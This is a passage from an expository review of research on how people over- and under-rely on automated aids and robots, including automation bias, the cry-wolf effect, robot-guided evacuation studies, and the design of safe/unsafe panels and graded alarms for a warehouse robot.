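| Together, without feedback | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Together, with feedback | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Best possible together (from the formula) | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Students with the good aid did significantly better than students working alone only when they received feedback, and even then they would have done slightly better by copying the aid. Students with the poor aid did worse than they had done alone, with or without feedback.

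Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that people underuse good aids and overuse poor ones. The first claim is well supported, but the second is doubtful. The formula gives a justified shift of about 0.5 for the poor aid, and the students' average shifts were between 0.2 and 0.6, so they gave its cues roughly the right weight. They still did worse with the aid than without it. Perhaps they looked at the bars less carefully once a cue was on the screen, or perhaps they were tired, since the aided block always came last and was more than three times as long as the unaided one.

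A common explanation for underuse is overconfidence, in which people follow an aid only if they trust it more than themselves. The students did rate the good aid about as highly as their own decisions, although it was clearly better. But the more self-confident students did not use the aid less. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people treat the aid as a teammate, so they feel obliged both to contribute something themselves and to accept some of its advice, however good or bad that advice is. The experiment did not test this idea.

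### Why people stop checking

In the experiments with dots and bars, participants had nothing to do except look at the picture, so the results show how people weigh evidence already in front of them. The worker in the aisle also has to decide whether to gather any evidence, and each look at the arm takes time from her own work. Complacency is a failure to look, so a person can be complacent about a panel and still give its verdicts too little weight when she does look. Wiczorek and Meyer also note that research on complacency mostly involves monitoring tasks with very reliable systems, whereas alarm studies tend to find underuse.

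Experience with an accurate panel discourages workers from checking the arm themselves. If the panel has 95% sensitivity and specificity and 4% of situations are dangerous, about one "safe" verdict in 460 is wrong. A worker who reads 100 "safe" verdicts has an 80% chance of seeing no wrong ones, and after 300 the chance is still about 50%. If only one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, one "safe" verdict in 19,000 is wrong. At ten approaches an hour, she would have to check the arm for about a working year to catch one error. Because she discovers an error only if she checks or gets hurt, the panel seems more reliable to her when she checks less.

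Some reduction in checking is reasonable. Suppose there is one wrong "safe" in 19,000, one missed danger in a hundred injures someone, and each injury results in the equivalent of a year's lost work. A look that reliably catches the error then saves an average of 3.6 seconds of work. By this estimate, a one-second glance is worthwhile and a ten-second inspection is not, so complacency begins when an operator stops glancing too. The estimate is crude and ignores the pain of an injury.

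*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that overloaded people either accept a system's output to save effort or stop using the system because it adds to their workload. When people are searching through images, tiredness can lead them to look only at what the system has highlighted. A picker in a hurry might accept the panel's verdict if it saves her from checking the arm herself, or ignore the panel if reading it is an extra task.

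In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 participants steered a ship on a screen among six others and had to work out which one was stalking or approaching them. Each move revealed a little more evidence, and they could answer whenever they felt sure. In earlier studies, people without help had been right about half the time. An aid that highlighted the most suspicious ship saved participants effort and made them faster and more accurate, but they still fell short of the best possible performance. Quicker decisions are therefore not by themselves a sign of complacency.

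Patton and colleagues, citing a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey among others, describe how people who depend too much on automation stop attending to the raw data. When the automation fails, which is rare, they react badly because they have lost track of the situation. They may also forget how to do the task, or never learn it. A worker who has always relied on the green word to decide when to walk may not know what the arm looks like just before it swings. Patton and colleagues also point out that an aid that reduces workload can instead help people learn the task, because it leaves them more capacity to learn.

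A wrong cue can do harm even when people are looking. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested 20 participants who searched medical images with the help of computer prompts. Their d′ was highest with correct prompts, lower with no prompts, and lowest with wrong ones. People who simply give weight to the prompts would produce the same pattern, so this does not show that the wrong prompts made the images harder to tell apart. The ideal worker in the first example always has a d′ of 2, but she steps back from 99% of dangerous situations and 0.7% of harmless ones when the panel is right, and from 32% of dangerous situations and 68% of harmless ones when it is wrong. Calculating her d′ separately for right and wrong verdicts would give about 4.9 and −0.9.

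### Why people ignore warnings

Designers of alarm systems usually set the threshold low so that the system misses as little as possible. Wiczorek and Meyer call this the fail-safe approach and say it causes the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related work. People who experience many false alarms trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Wiczorek and Meyer add that accidents in safety-related work often follow an inadequate response to an alarm.

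Workers can ignore more correct warnings than the system misses dangers. When people cannot see the evidence behind an alarm, they tend to respond to it about as often as it is right, according to research that Bartlett and McCarley cite. This is called probability matching. The panel described earlier gives 10,000 verdicts, including 380 correct warnings, 480 false alarms and 20 false "safe" verdicts. Its warnings are right 44% of the time, so a worker who responds to a random 44% of them ignores about 212 correct warnings, more than ten times the number of dangers that the panel misses.

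By the benchmark, a worker with no other evidence should respond to every one of these warnings if a miss is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a needless step back. If only one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, she should still respond if a miss is more than 53 times as bad. But each time she responds, she immediately loses a few seconds, and she rarely finds out what she prevented. For the same reason, she may mute the panel or turn it to the wall if she can, and she then misses the correct warnings along with the false ones.

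The worker notices the 480 false alarms because she stops and nothing happens, but she rarely notices the 20 false "safe" verdicts. Over the same months, she can therefore learn both to ignore the panel's warnings and to stop checking when it shows "safe". Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would make the warnings more believable, but it would also produce more false "safe" verdicts, which nobody is checking for.

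### Experts under time pressure

Most of the people in these studies had no training in the task, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, most of them with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. For half of the images, they worked against a ten-second countdown.

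The AI improved the estimates overall. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also recorded whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 aided judgements (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI gave an estimate on the wrong side, as the AI did. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong without the AI followed it to the correct side.

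The 7% is hard to compare with other results. It is a share of all 560 judgements, including many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among experts who were right and then received wrong advice must be higher. However, some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI, because experts' estimates vary from day to day and nobody repeated the task without it. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11% for the same kind of reversal. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of several studies, in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical decision by 26%.

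Reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, with 19 in each condition. The average error in these cases was larger under the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but the cases were so few and the errors so scattered that the difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when short of time. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Elsewhere, some studies have found that time pressure increases reliance on automation, and others that it reduces it.

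Rosbach and colleagues call this movement towards the AI an anchoring effect, meaning that people's estimates shift towards a number they have seen. By the benchmark, some movement is good use of evidence, and here it went with smaller errors on average. The experts moved less when the advice was poor, but they still moved towards it somewhat, which is stronger evidence of bias than the movement overall.

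Experts with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident working alone. Experts who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more, but agreeing with it may have raised their confidence. A supervisor therefore can't infer from a worker's confidence in front of a panel that she has checked the scene.

### Nine studies against four

Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed studies of people who analyse data with an AI system's help. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not. The count is approximate because one study appears twice in the list of nine. It also doesn't show how large the effects were, and a small study may fail to find a bias that exists.

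The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in studies where specialists did a realistic version of their own job, and all four studies that found no bias were of this type. Five of the studies that did find it used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the outcome. Two others used people with professional knowledge but gave them tasks outside their normal work. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the studies that didn't test specialists this way had no reason to review the recommendations properly. Several of those studies also asked for predictions of future events, which are harder to check, so motivation may not be the whole explanation.

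People can also follow advice selectively. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants showed no general automation bias but were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative advice about members of an ethnic minority when it matched a stereotype. A worker who is behind schedule might likewise accept a "safe" verdict that lets her continue more readily than an "unsafe" one that makes her wait, although the experiment did not test this.

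Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach gave 260 people an algorithm's scores for job applicants. When asked directly, about 60% of those who received biased scores did not report noticing the bias. But as a group, everyone who received biased scores changed more of them than people who received unbiased ones. They had evidently sensed that something was wrong without being able to name it. Researchers who ask operators whether a system makes mistakes can therefore underestimate how much the operators have already adjusted to those mistakes.

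Like the specialists, the warehouse worker knows her job and would suffer the consequences of a mistake. But their job was to examine each case, including the AI's recommendation, while hers is to move cartons, and she only passes the panel on the way. The weak evidence of automation bias among specialists is therefore little reassurance that she is free of it.

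## Experiments on over-trust in robots

The aids in those experiments were cues and numbers on a screen, whereas a robot is in the same room as the person. People have followed a robot through a smoky building and let one into a locked dormitory. Over-trust is a mistaken belief, whereas over-reliance is behaviour. A person can over-trust a robot by overrating its ability or by underrating the danger, and the best-known experiment does not clearly separate these two errors.

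### The guide robot and the fire alarm

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had just made mistakes. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the volunteers were mostly college students and did not know what the study was about. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led them to a conference room while a hidden researcher steered it. For some volunteers, it first entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

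The volunteers closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, with white arms that served as pointers. The robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

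All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it fail minutes before. Another 16 took part in exploratory tests of other failures. For several volunteers, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Some volunteers later saw it point to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most of them still did not leave the way they had come in.

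Accounts of the full group of 42 differ slightly. According to Wagner (2018), in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, 27 of the 29 people who had seen a failure followed the robot or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not. Robinette told R&D World that three people left by the marked exit, one more than Wagner's figures allow. Either way, everyone who left by that exit came from the exploratory tests.

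The main result comes from 13 people who had seen the robot fail, all of whom still followed it. By the calculation for tests without a failure, this result is compatible with up to 21% of people refusing to follow such a robot. The experiment therefore rules out a collapse of trust, but trust may still have fallen moderately.

The volunteers also had some reason to follow the robot. The smoke was in the hallway they had entered through, so another exit could have seemed better even without a robot. The tests with the dark room are stronger evidence of over-trust, because nothing about that room suggested a way out, but they involved only a few people.

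### Why the volunteers followed it

When the researchers asked the volunteers whether they had trusted the robot, 81% indicated that following it meant they had. Wagner thinks they worked out this answer afterwards from what they had done. Most volunteers had noticed the robot's earlier mistake, but they may have seen bad driving on the way to a meeting as irrelevant to whether the robot knew the emergency exits.

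Several volunteers explained the danger away as part of the experiment. Others said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. These people may have correctly judged the robot unreliable and followed it because they thought a mistake would have no consequences for them.

Many participants did not notice the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. Wagner points out that people who see only one way out have not really decided to trust the robot. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute release, another explanation is that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure.

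If people followed the robot because it held their attention, a bright panel in the warehouse could likewise draw the worker's eyes away from the arm. But if they followed it because they thought the fire was staged, the result is weak evidence of how a worker who knows the arm is real would behave.

A later experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), confirmed that people readily follow a robot in an alarm. Researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. Of the 112 participants, 95% followed it. The study compared individuals with groups and tested two approaches to robot design, so it does not settle how much a robot's earlier failure affects whether people follow it.

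### Virtual mazes, where failure did reduce trust

In a simulation, one failure discouraged many people from using a guide robot again. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited people online to find their way out of two virtual mazes laid out like offices. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. A good robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. A bad one took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

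In one version, participants could lose a bonus of $1 by being slow. In the other, the researchers asked them to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would "survive" only if they got out in time. The last three rows of the table cover only people who had chosen the robot in the first maze.

| | Bonus at stake | Simulated survival at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot in the first maze | 85% of 106 | 70% of 129 |
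| Chose it again after good guidance | 83% of 30 | 97% of 30 |
| Chose it again after a failure | 70% of 60 | 50% of 60 |
| Fall in stated trust after a failure | 53% | 53% |

Stated trust fell equally in both versions, but use of the robot did not. When only a bonus was at stake, many participants kept using a robot they said they did not trust, some out of curiosity and others because they thought poor guidance was better than none. An observer who saw only their choices would have overestimated their trust. Whether the robot had taken a detour or failed to find the exit made no significant difference.

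Wagner also describes a simulation with nearly the same scenario as the staged fire. A robot led participants through a virtual office to a meeting room by a needlessly long route. An emergency followed, and the robot offered to guide them out. Far fewer participants accepted than when the robot had taken the direct route. The scenario alone therefore cannot explain why the robot's failure made so little difference in the real building.

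The most plausible explanation for the different results is that participants in the simulations had to say whether they wanted the robot's help, which reminded them that they could refuse. In the real building, the robot was already pointing and the alarm was sounding, and many people never noticed the alternative. But the experiments also differed in the kind of people who took part, the physical presence of the robot and the stress of real smoke, and no comparison isolates any one of these factors. The 2023 study also casts doubt on this explanation, because its robot made an offer too and nearly everyone accepted.

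### Odd requests

Physical robots can also get people to do things that make little sense. Salem and colleagues (2015) tested whether a robot's errors would stop people from carrying out its unusual requests. According to Robinette and colleagues, participants did what the robot asked despite its errors. Robinette and colleagues suggest that their own participants were less forgiving of errors because they were focused on escaping quickly, but note that Salem's experiment, unlike theirs, took place in the real world.

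Salem and colleagues treated compliance with the robot's suggestions as trust. That is debatable, because a guest in a laboratory may follow an odd suggestion out of politeness or curiosity, or because the researchers presumably approve. The bonus version of the maze shows that people's use of a robot can differ greatly from their trust in it.

A robot's physical presence may add to the pressure to comply. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which a robot suggested throwing books into the trash. People complied more often when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on a screen.

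In another experiment, which Wagner recounts, the robot itself was the possible danger. It waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time, and individuals did so about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food-delivery robot. Of the 15 participants who identified it as a potential bomb threat, 13 still let it in, though they may have judged the risk to be tiny.

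### When the robot disagrees at random

Holbrook and colleagues measured how often people give up their own judgement when they cannot check the robot's. They presented the task as a drone-warfare simulation and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as containing enemies and half as containing civilians. One image then reappeared unmarked, and participants had to remember how it had been marked.

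A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, regardless of whether the participant was right. Participants never learned which answers were correct.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
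| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Answers that were right after it disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The fall in accuracy applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, participants almost always kept their answer, so the loss over all trials was about half as large, roughly 9 and 12 percentage points in the two experiments. The robot's agreement, though random, raised participants' confidence in an unchanged answer by 16 points in both experiments.

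The robot's appearance made little difference to its influence. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid swayed participants no more than a projection of it did. Online, participants reversed 68% of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed, 69% when a talking machine with a camera did, and 65% when the same machine gave its answer in a text box. That text box, which showed only "enemy" or "ally", is similar to the panel in the aisle. A one-word verdict may therefore sway people nearly as much as a robot with a face and a voice, at least in a task of this kind.

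Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people strongly tend to over-trust unreliable AI. They suggest that participants could have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half of the time and had admitted that it could be wrong. Twelve trials are too few to support that inference. A robot that was right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the participants', would still disagree with people who were right 72% of the time in about four trials out of 12. It would disagree with about one in six of those people in six or more trials.

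The participants' behaviour also looks fairly sensible given what they believed. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Participants mostly reversed answers they had doubted from the start; in the laboratory, their initial confidence averaged 49% for the answers they reversed and 66% for those they kept. They were also less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, which suggests that they considered the consequences.

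The participants wrongly assumed that a robot of unknown quality was good. Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew that their aid was right 93% of the time but gave it too little weight. These results can both hold because judging how good an aid is differs from deciding how much weight to give a known accuracy. If a supplier installs a panel without stating its error rates, workers have to guess how reliable it is, and the robot experiment suggests that they will overestimate it.

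People may be more sceptical of a robot's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned the robot's understanding, and none of those it advised mentioned following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But these are written comments, and people who follow a robot can always give reasons of their own. Judging whether a robot arm is about to swing is also a matter of perception rather than morals, like judging the images, and people may think machines are better at it.

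### Working beside a robot

Participants in these experiments met the robot once, whereas a warehouse worker may pass the same robot every day for years. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* (Hopko, Wang and Mehta, 2022) reviewed 61 experiments published between 2000 and 2020 in which people shared a workspace with a robot. The experiments most often measured trust (20 studies), followed by mental workload (19) and anxiety (15). Excluding four unusually large surveys, the studies that reported a sample size had an average of 21 participants. The average age was 27, and only 13 of the 61 papers explicitly reported whether participants had worked with such robots before.

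Questionnaires were the most common way to measure everything except fatigue. They can show that a worker is uneasy, but not what she would do if the arm moved unexpectedly. For that, an engineer needs to observe behaviour:

- The distance she keeps shows how much room she has if something goes wrong, though she may keep away because she dislikes the noise.
- Her gaze shows whether she checks the arm before she walks, but not whether she understands what she sees.
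- The time she takes to reach the stop button shows whether her supervision could prevent an injury.

Even a fully attentive operator may react too slowly to replace an automatic safety function. If the operator needs two seconds to look up, understand the situation and press the button, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 m before it begins to brake. With the fast automatic system in the warehouse example, it travelled 0.1 m.

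Hopko and colleagues report that as people come to trust a robot more, they rely on it more, give it more tasks and supervise it less. Supervisors also tend to perform worse the more reliable the robot is. Attention declines during long, monotonous tasks where errors are rare, such as supervising a reliable robot. The worker can then lose situation awareness, which involves perceiving what the robot is doing, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

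It is less clear how much this raises the number of injuries. Most of the studies in the review changed something about the robot and measured how people felt, but few showed how those feelings affected performance. There is more evidence that trust leads to less supervision than that less supervision leads to accidents.

Visible failures can make operators rely on a robot less. Robinette and colleagues cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which operators could interrupt a robot's autonomous operation, and typically stopped using the autonomous mode when the robot performed poorly. Their task was closer to a supervisor's job than following a robot guide through a building is, because they could take over. But operators can react this way only if they notice the failure, which is easy when a robot drives badly but not when a panel wrongly shows "safe".

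*The Development of Overtrust* uses a design closer to this problem. Participants imagined that a robot was feeding their cat while they were on holiday. They could call to check whether the feeding had worked, but would then miss something more entertaining, such as a jungle trip. After a number of successful feedings, the robot failed. The design measures whether people still check after a run of successes when checking means missing something else, which is the decision a busy worker faces each time she passes the arm. However, the risk to the cat was imaginary, and an imagined jungle trip is a weak substitute for a real deadline.

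### Feeling safe and being safe

A high safety rating may not refer to physical safety. Holbrook and colleagues' participants rated the online robots between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5 for "safety", using a standard questionnaire. The score comes from two questions, essentially about whether the person feels calm or agitated, not whether a robot could hit anyone. The machine that showed only text scored higher than the humanoid, perhaps because it did not visibly object when participants disagreed with it.

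People's sense of safety can also change while the hazard stays the same. Pereira and colleagues' participants felt safer after twelve trials than after one, although the rules that controlled the robot had not changed. Some of that increase was justified, because they had learned how the robot behaved. But people would grow just as comfortable beside a robot with an undetected blind spot, because it would seem harmless until it failed.

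Hopko and colleagues note that people who trust a robot too little may refuse to use it, however capable it is, and that overload and anxiety can lead to more errors. How safe workers feel is therefore worth measuring, but separately from the physical hazard. An engineer could record the robot's speed and its distance from workers, and ask them at the same moments to rate how safe they feel. If their ratings are just as high when the robot is closer than the protective separation distance as when it is farther away, the ratings are no guide to the hazard.

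### From a guide robot to a panel in the aisle

Most of the robots in these experiments gave advice about something other than themselves, such as an exit or a target, whereas the panel gives a verdict on the danger from the robot it is attached to. A worker might discount that verdict because it comes from the robot itself, or might trust it more, assuming that the robot has the best information about its own movements. The dormitory study is the closest to this case, but its robot asked for a favour and made no claim about its own safety.

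The worker can also look at the arm herself, whereas the evacuees could not see whether the exit at the back was open. On any one occasion, she therefore has less reason to follow the verdict blindly than they had to follow the robot. But she passes the arm many times a day, and each check takes time.

Participants in a staged emergency can reasonably assume that someone is keeping them safe. Ethics boards do not let researchers put people in real danger, as Wagner notes, and some of the volunteers evidently relied on this. Their behaviour is still relevant to workplaces, because workers make a similar assumption about their employer. A worker who knows that the robot has a certified scanner may think that a wrong "safe" on the panel cannot hurt her. Unlike the volunteers, she is right only about the hazards that the scanner covers, which do not include a carton falling from the gripper.

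The finding about earlier failures is the least applicable to safe/unsafe verdicts. The volunteers saw the robot fail minutes before they had to decide, but a worker rarely finds out that a "safe" verdict was wrong. It therefore matters more whether she keeps looking for wrong verdicts than whether she would still trust the system after learning of one.

To test that directly, researchers could lock the robot's drives without telling the workers, leave the arm in a position from which it would normally swing, and show a false "safe". They would record how often workers look at the arm before walking past, and compare this with how often they look in similar approaches with the panel off. The test should come after weeks of normal use, because workers scrutinize a new panel more closely at first. The researchers would also need to measure how well the workers judge the arm unaided, since even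 the ideal worker in the earlier example walked on after 68% of false "safe" verdicts.

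## How the display of a verdict changes decisions

The same test could compare different panels, because a worker's response to a verdict depends on how the panel presents it as well as on how often the verdicts are right. Much of the research on this is about whether an alarm should have more than two states.

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms, which have several thresholds instead of one. A score just above the lowest threshold produces a mild warning, and a very high score produces a full alarm. They compared a four-level alarm with a two-state one in a study of only four people, and the extra levels helped only when the participants' workload was high.

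Levels can also indicate urgency. A car's collision warning becomes stronger as the time to impact shrinks, even if the software detected the obstacle with full confidence from the start. Farooq and colleagues' label "potentially unsafe" is closer to an urgency level, because it covers a range of distances. A worker who sees an amber light with no explanation cannot tell whether it indicates low confidence or a definite danger that is still some distance away. She should look more closely in the first case and start moving away in the second.

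### Graded alarms in a simulated chemical plant

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, gave 60 people two jobs at once. An alarm system assessed a new container of chemicals every eight seconds, and participants could click "repair" if they thought the container was faulty. Meanwhile, they ordered supplies, which took some mental arithmetic. They earned points for correct orders and lost points for wrong decisions about containers.

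Half of the participants used a system with a red light and a green light. The other half used one that also had an amber light with the message "molecular weight is possibly too high". Both systems flagged 68 of every 100 containers, but the three-light system gave 16 of them a red alarm, which was right for 14, and 52 an amber warning, which was right much less often. Some participants in each group could also open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

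| | Two-state, red | Three-state, red | Three-state, amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| No picture available: repaired | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Picture available: repaired without looking | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Picture available: looked first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When no picture was available, people with the three-state alarm made fewer wrong decisions than those with the two-state alarm, but both groups made equally few when they could open one. The three-state group completed more orders with or without the picture, probably because they spent less time on the alarms. Based on the figures in the table, they opened about 54 pictures per 100 containers, compared with 63 in the two-state group.

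The amber light did not get rid of the cry-wolf effect, because participants without the picture ignored 69% of the amber warnings. In a later experiment with similar settings, 29% of amber warnings were correct. At that rate, about 15 of the 52 containers with an amber light would have been faulty, and participants would have let about ten of them through.

### When a higher threshold reduces misses

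That later experiment, reported in *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020), compared four systems in the same simulated plant. Sixty students took part, but one was left out of the analysis because of missing data. Participants could not check the containers, 30% of which were faulty. Before the main test, they saw how many of their system's verdicts had been right and wrong.

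| System | Share of alerts that were right | What most people did |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state, low threshold | 43% | Responded to some alarms |
| Three-state | 88% (alarms), 29% (warnings) | Responded to nearly all alarms and some warnings |
| Four-state | 88% (alarms), 50% (upper warnings), 18% (lower warnings) | Responded to nearly all alarms and ignored the lower warnings |
| Two-state, high threshold | 69% | Responded to nearly all alarms |

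People missed significantly fewer faults with the high-threshold system than with any of the others, although the system itself was designed to miss more. They were better at telling good containers from faulty ones with the four-state system than with the low-threshold system, but the three-state system brought no significant improvement. Ten of the 14 people who used the four-state system treated the lower warnings as if the light were green, which in effect gave them a higher threshold.

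Of every 100 containers, 30 are faulty. The high-threshold system flags about 22 of these, along with 10 good ones, so a person who responds to every alarm misses about eight faults. The low-threshold system flags about 29 of the faulty containers, along with 38 good ones. A person who responds to a random 67% of those alarms misses about 11 faults, and one who responds to 43% misses 17 or 18. People therefore catch more faults with the lower threshold only if they respond to more than about three quarters of its alarms.

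How often people respond to alarms depends strongly on how often the alarms are right. According to Zirk and colleagues, an experiment by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek found that the share of people who responded to nearly every alarm was 8% when half the alarms were right and 90% when nine in ten were. When fewer than four in ten were right, many more people ignored nearly all of them. In the warehouse log, 43% of the warnings were right.

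In the plant, a missed fault and a needless repair each lost two points. In the aisle, a miss is far worse, and the worker can see the arm, so the plant result does not justify raising the panel's threshold and changing nothing else. The engineer can set separate thresholds for the robot and the worker. The software can slow the robot at a low score, because the robot responds to every warning and a needless slowdown loses only a few seconds. The panel can warn the worker only at a higher score, so that most of the warnings she sees are right.

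### When extra levels did not help

More information about the software's certainty often makes no difference. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) reused their task with orange and blue dots and an aid that was right 93% of the time. In three experiments, the aid gave its answer and showed the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a phrase or a phrase with a graphic. People did about equally well with every format, but fell well short of the best possible performance.

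The position of the information may matter more than its format. In *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty*, Ben Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer (2025) let people decide on each trial whether to ask for an aid's advice. Graded advice worked best when it was merged with the picture people were judging. When the advice appeared separately, people asked for graded advice less often than two-state advice and performed worse with it, even though it contained more information. A percentage on the side of a robot is separate advice, because the worker has to look away from the arm to read it.

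Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested a display much like a robot's safe/unsafe panel. Students searched X-ray images of bags for weapons with an aid that showed either two messages ("Danger" and "Safe") or four ("Danger", "Warning", "Possible safe" and "Safe"). When the aid was right 90% of the time, the students' d′, a measure of how well they told bags with weapons from bags without, was about 2.8 with two messages and 1.9 with four. The aid alone had a d′ of 2.6. When the aid was right 70% or 80% of the time, the difference between the two displays was not significant.

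Each of these results comes from six people, so they are weak evidence that four messages do harm. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, although people with four messages and the best aid were, on average, less accurate than the aid too. In interviews, people with the 70% aid said they wanted more information from it, while those with the 90% aid were willing to follow its advice.

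Extra alert levels also cannot undo the effects of a threshold that is too low. In four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby aircraft, Colcombe found that more false alarms made people worse at their other tasks and three-level alerts did not prevent this.

### Words and colours

"Safe" can mean several things, whereas "no person detected" reports only what the software found. A worker who stands in front of the camera and reads "no person detected" knows immediately that the system has missed her. A green "safe" would not reveal this error, because it could be correct while she stands there. Similarly, "1 person detected" reveals that the system has missed someone when two people are in the aisle.

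This argument rests on logic, and the experiments on wording do not test it. Bartlett and McCarley varied how an aid expressed its certainty, not what it reported. Workers might also come to read "no person detected" as "safe" after a few weeks, so an engineer should ask them what they think it means once they are used to it.

A worker can recognise a red light from farther away than she can read a word. But Wiczorek and Manzey always paired a colour with a written message, so their results do not show what colour adds. They also recruited only people who reported no colour-vision deficiency, and Bartlett and McCarley's first experiment required normal colour vision, so the results do not cover workers who confuse red with green. Roughly one in twelve men of northern European descent have this difficulty, so each state should also have its own position or shape.

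Green is a poor choice for "no person detected" because people associate it with permission to go. A white light would show that the system is working without signaling that people may walk. No experiment described here has compared the two colors.

### "Cannot tell" and old verdicts

Zhou's settings show how a separate state for uncertainty could reduce misses. With two messages, the 90% aid called 66 of every 100 bags "Safe", and three of those contained a weapon. With four messages, it called 57 bags "Safe", of which one contained a weapon, and nine "Possible safe", of which two did. A person who inspected only those nine could find both weapons, and the remaining "Safe" verdicts would be wrong 1.8% of the time instead of 4.5%.

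The benefit of a "cannot tell" verdict depends on people inspecting the uncertain cases. If the verdict appears dozens of times a day and nothing happens, workers will probably ignore it, as most people with the four-state alarm ignored its lower warnings. The engineer should record how often it appears and why, so that someone can clean a dirty lens or put a lamp in a dark corner. The message can also include an instruction, such as "Camera blocked: watch the arm".

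The panel should also switch to this state when its verdict is too old, as it would when a camera repeats an image. Printing "0.5 s old" beside the word instead would be accurate but nearly useless, because the worker would have to figure out how far she and the arm had moved since then.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

An explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing. In their review of earlier work in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) note that explanations can raise trust without reliably improving decisions. They also note that people may take an explanation as an argument for the verdict when they should examine it as evidence.

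Suppose a panel shows "safe" and adds "because the arm's path is clear". To check this, the worker has to look at the arm and its path, as she would without the explanation. The explanation therefore makes the verdict more plausible but no easier to check. If she is busy, she may accept it instead of looking.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the task was, how much effort it took to understand the explanation and how much money was at stake. People were deciding whether checking the AI's answer was worth the effort, and an explanation could reduce over-reliance when it made checking easier.

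For the aisle, this suggests using a live camera picture with an outline around every person the software has detected. An operator can see at a glance if someone has no outline. The picture also combines the verdict with the evidence, as did the most successful display that Ben Yaakov and colleagues tested. But if a stack of cartons hides a worker from the camera, the picture will still look complete.

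Accessing the evidence also takes time. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants opened the picture of the container for nearly every uncertain alarm, but the picture was easy to read and always showed whether the alarm was correct. In an earlier experiment by Bustamante, which they describe, the extra information still left at least 12% uncertainty, and people with a graded alarm gained nothing from it. A small, grainy view of an aisle is more like Bustamante's information than the picture of the container.

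### Judging before seeing the verdict

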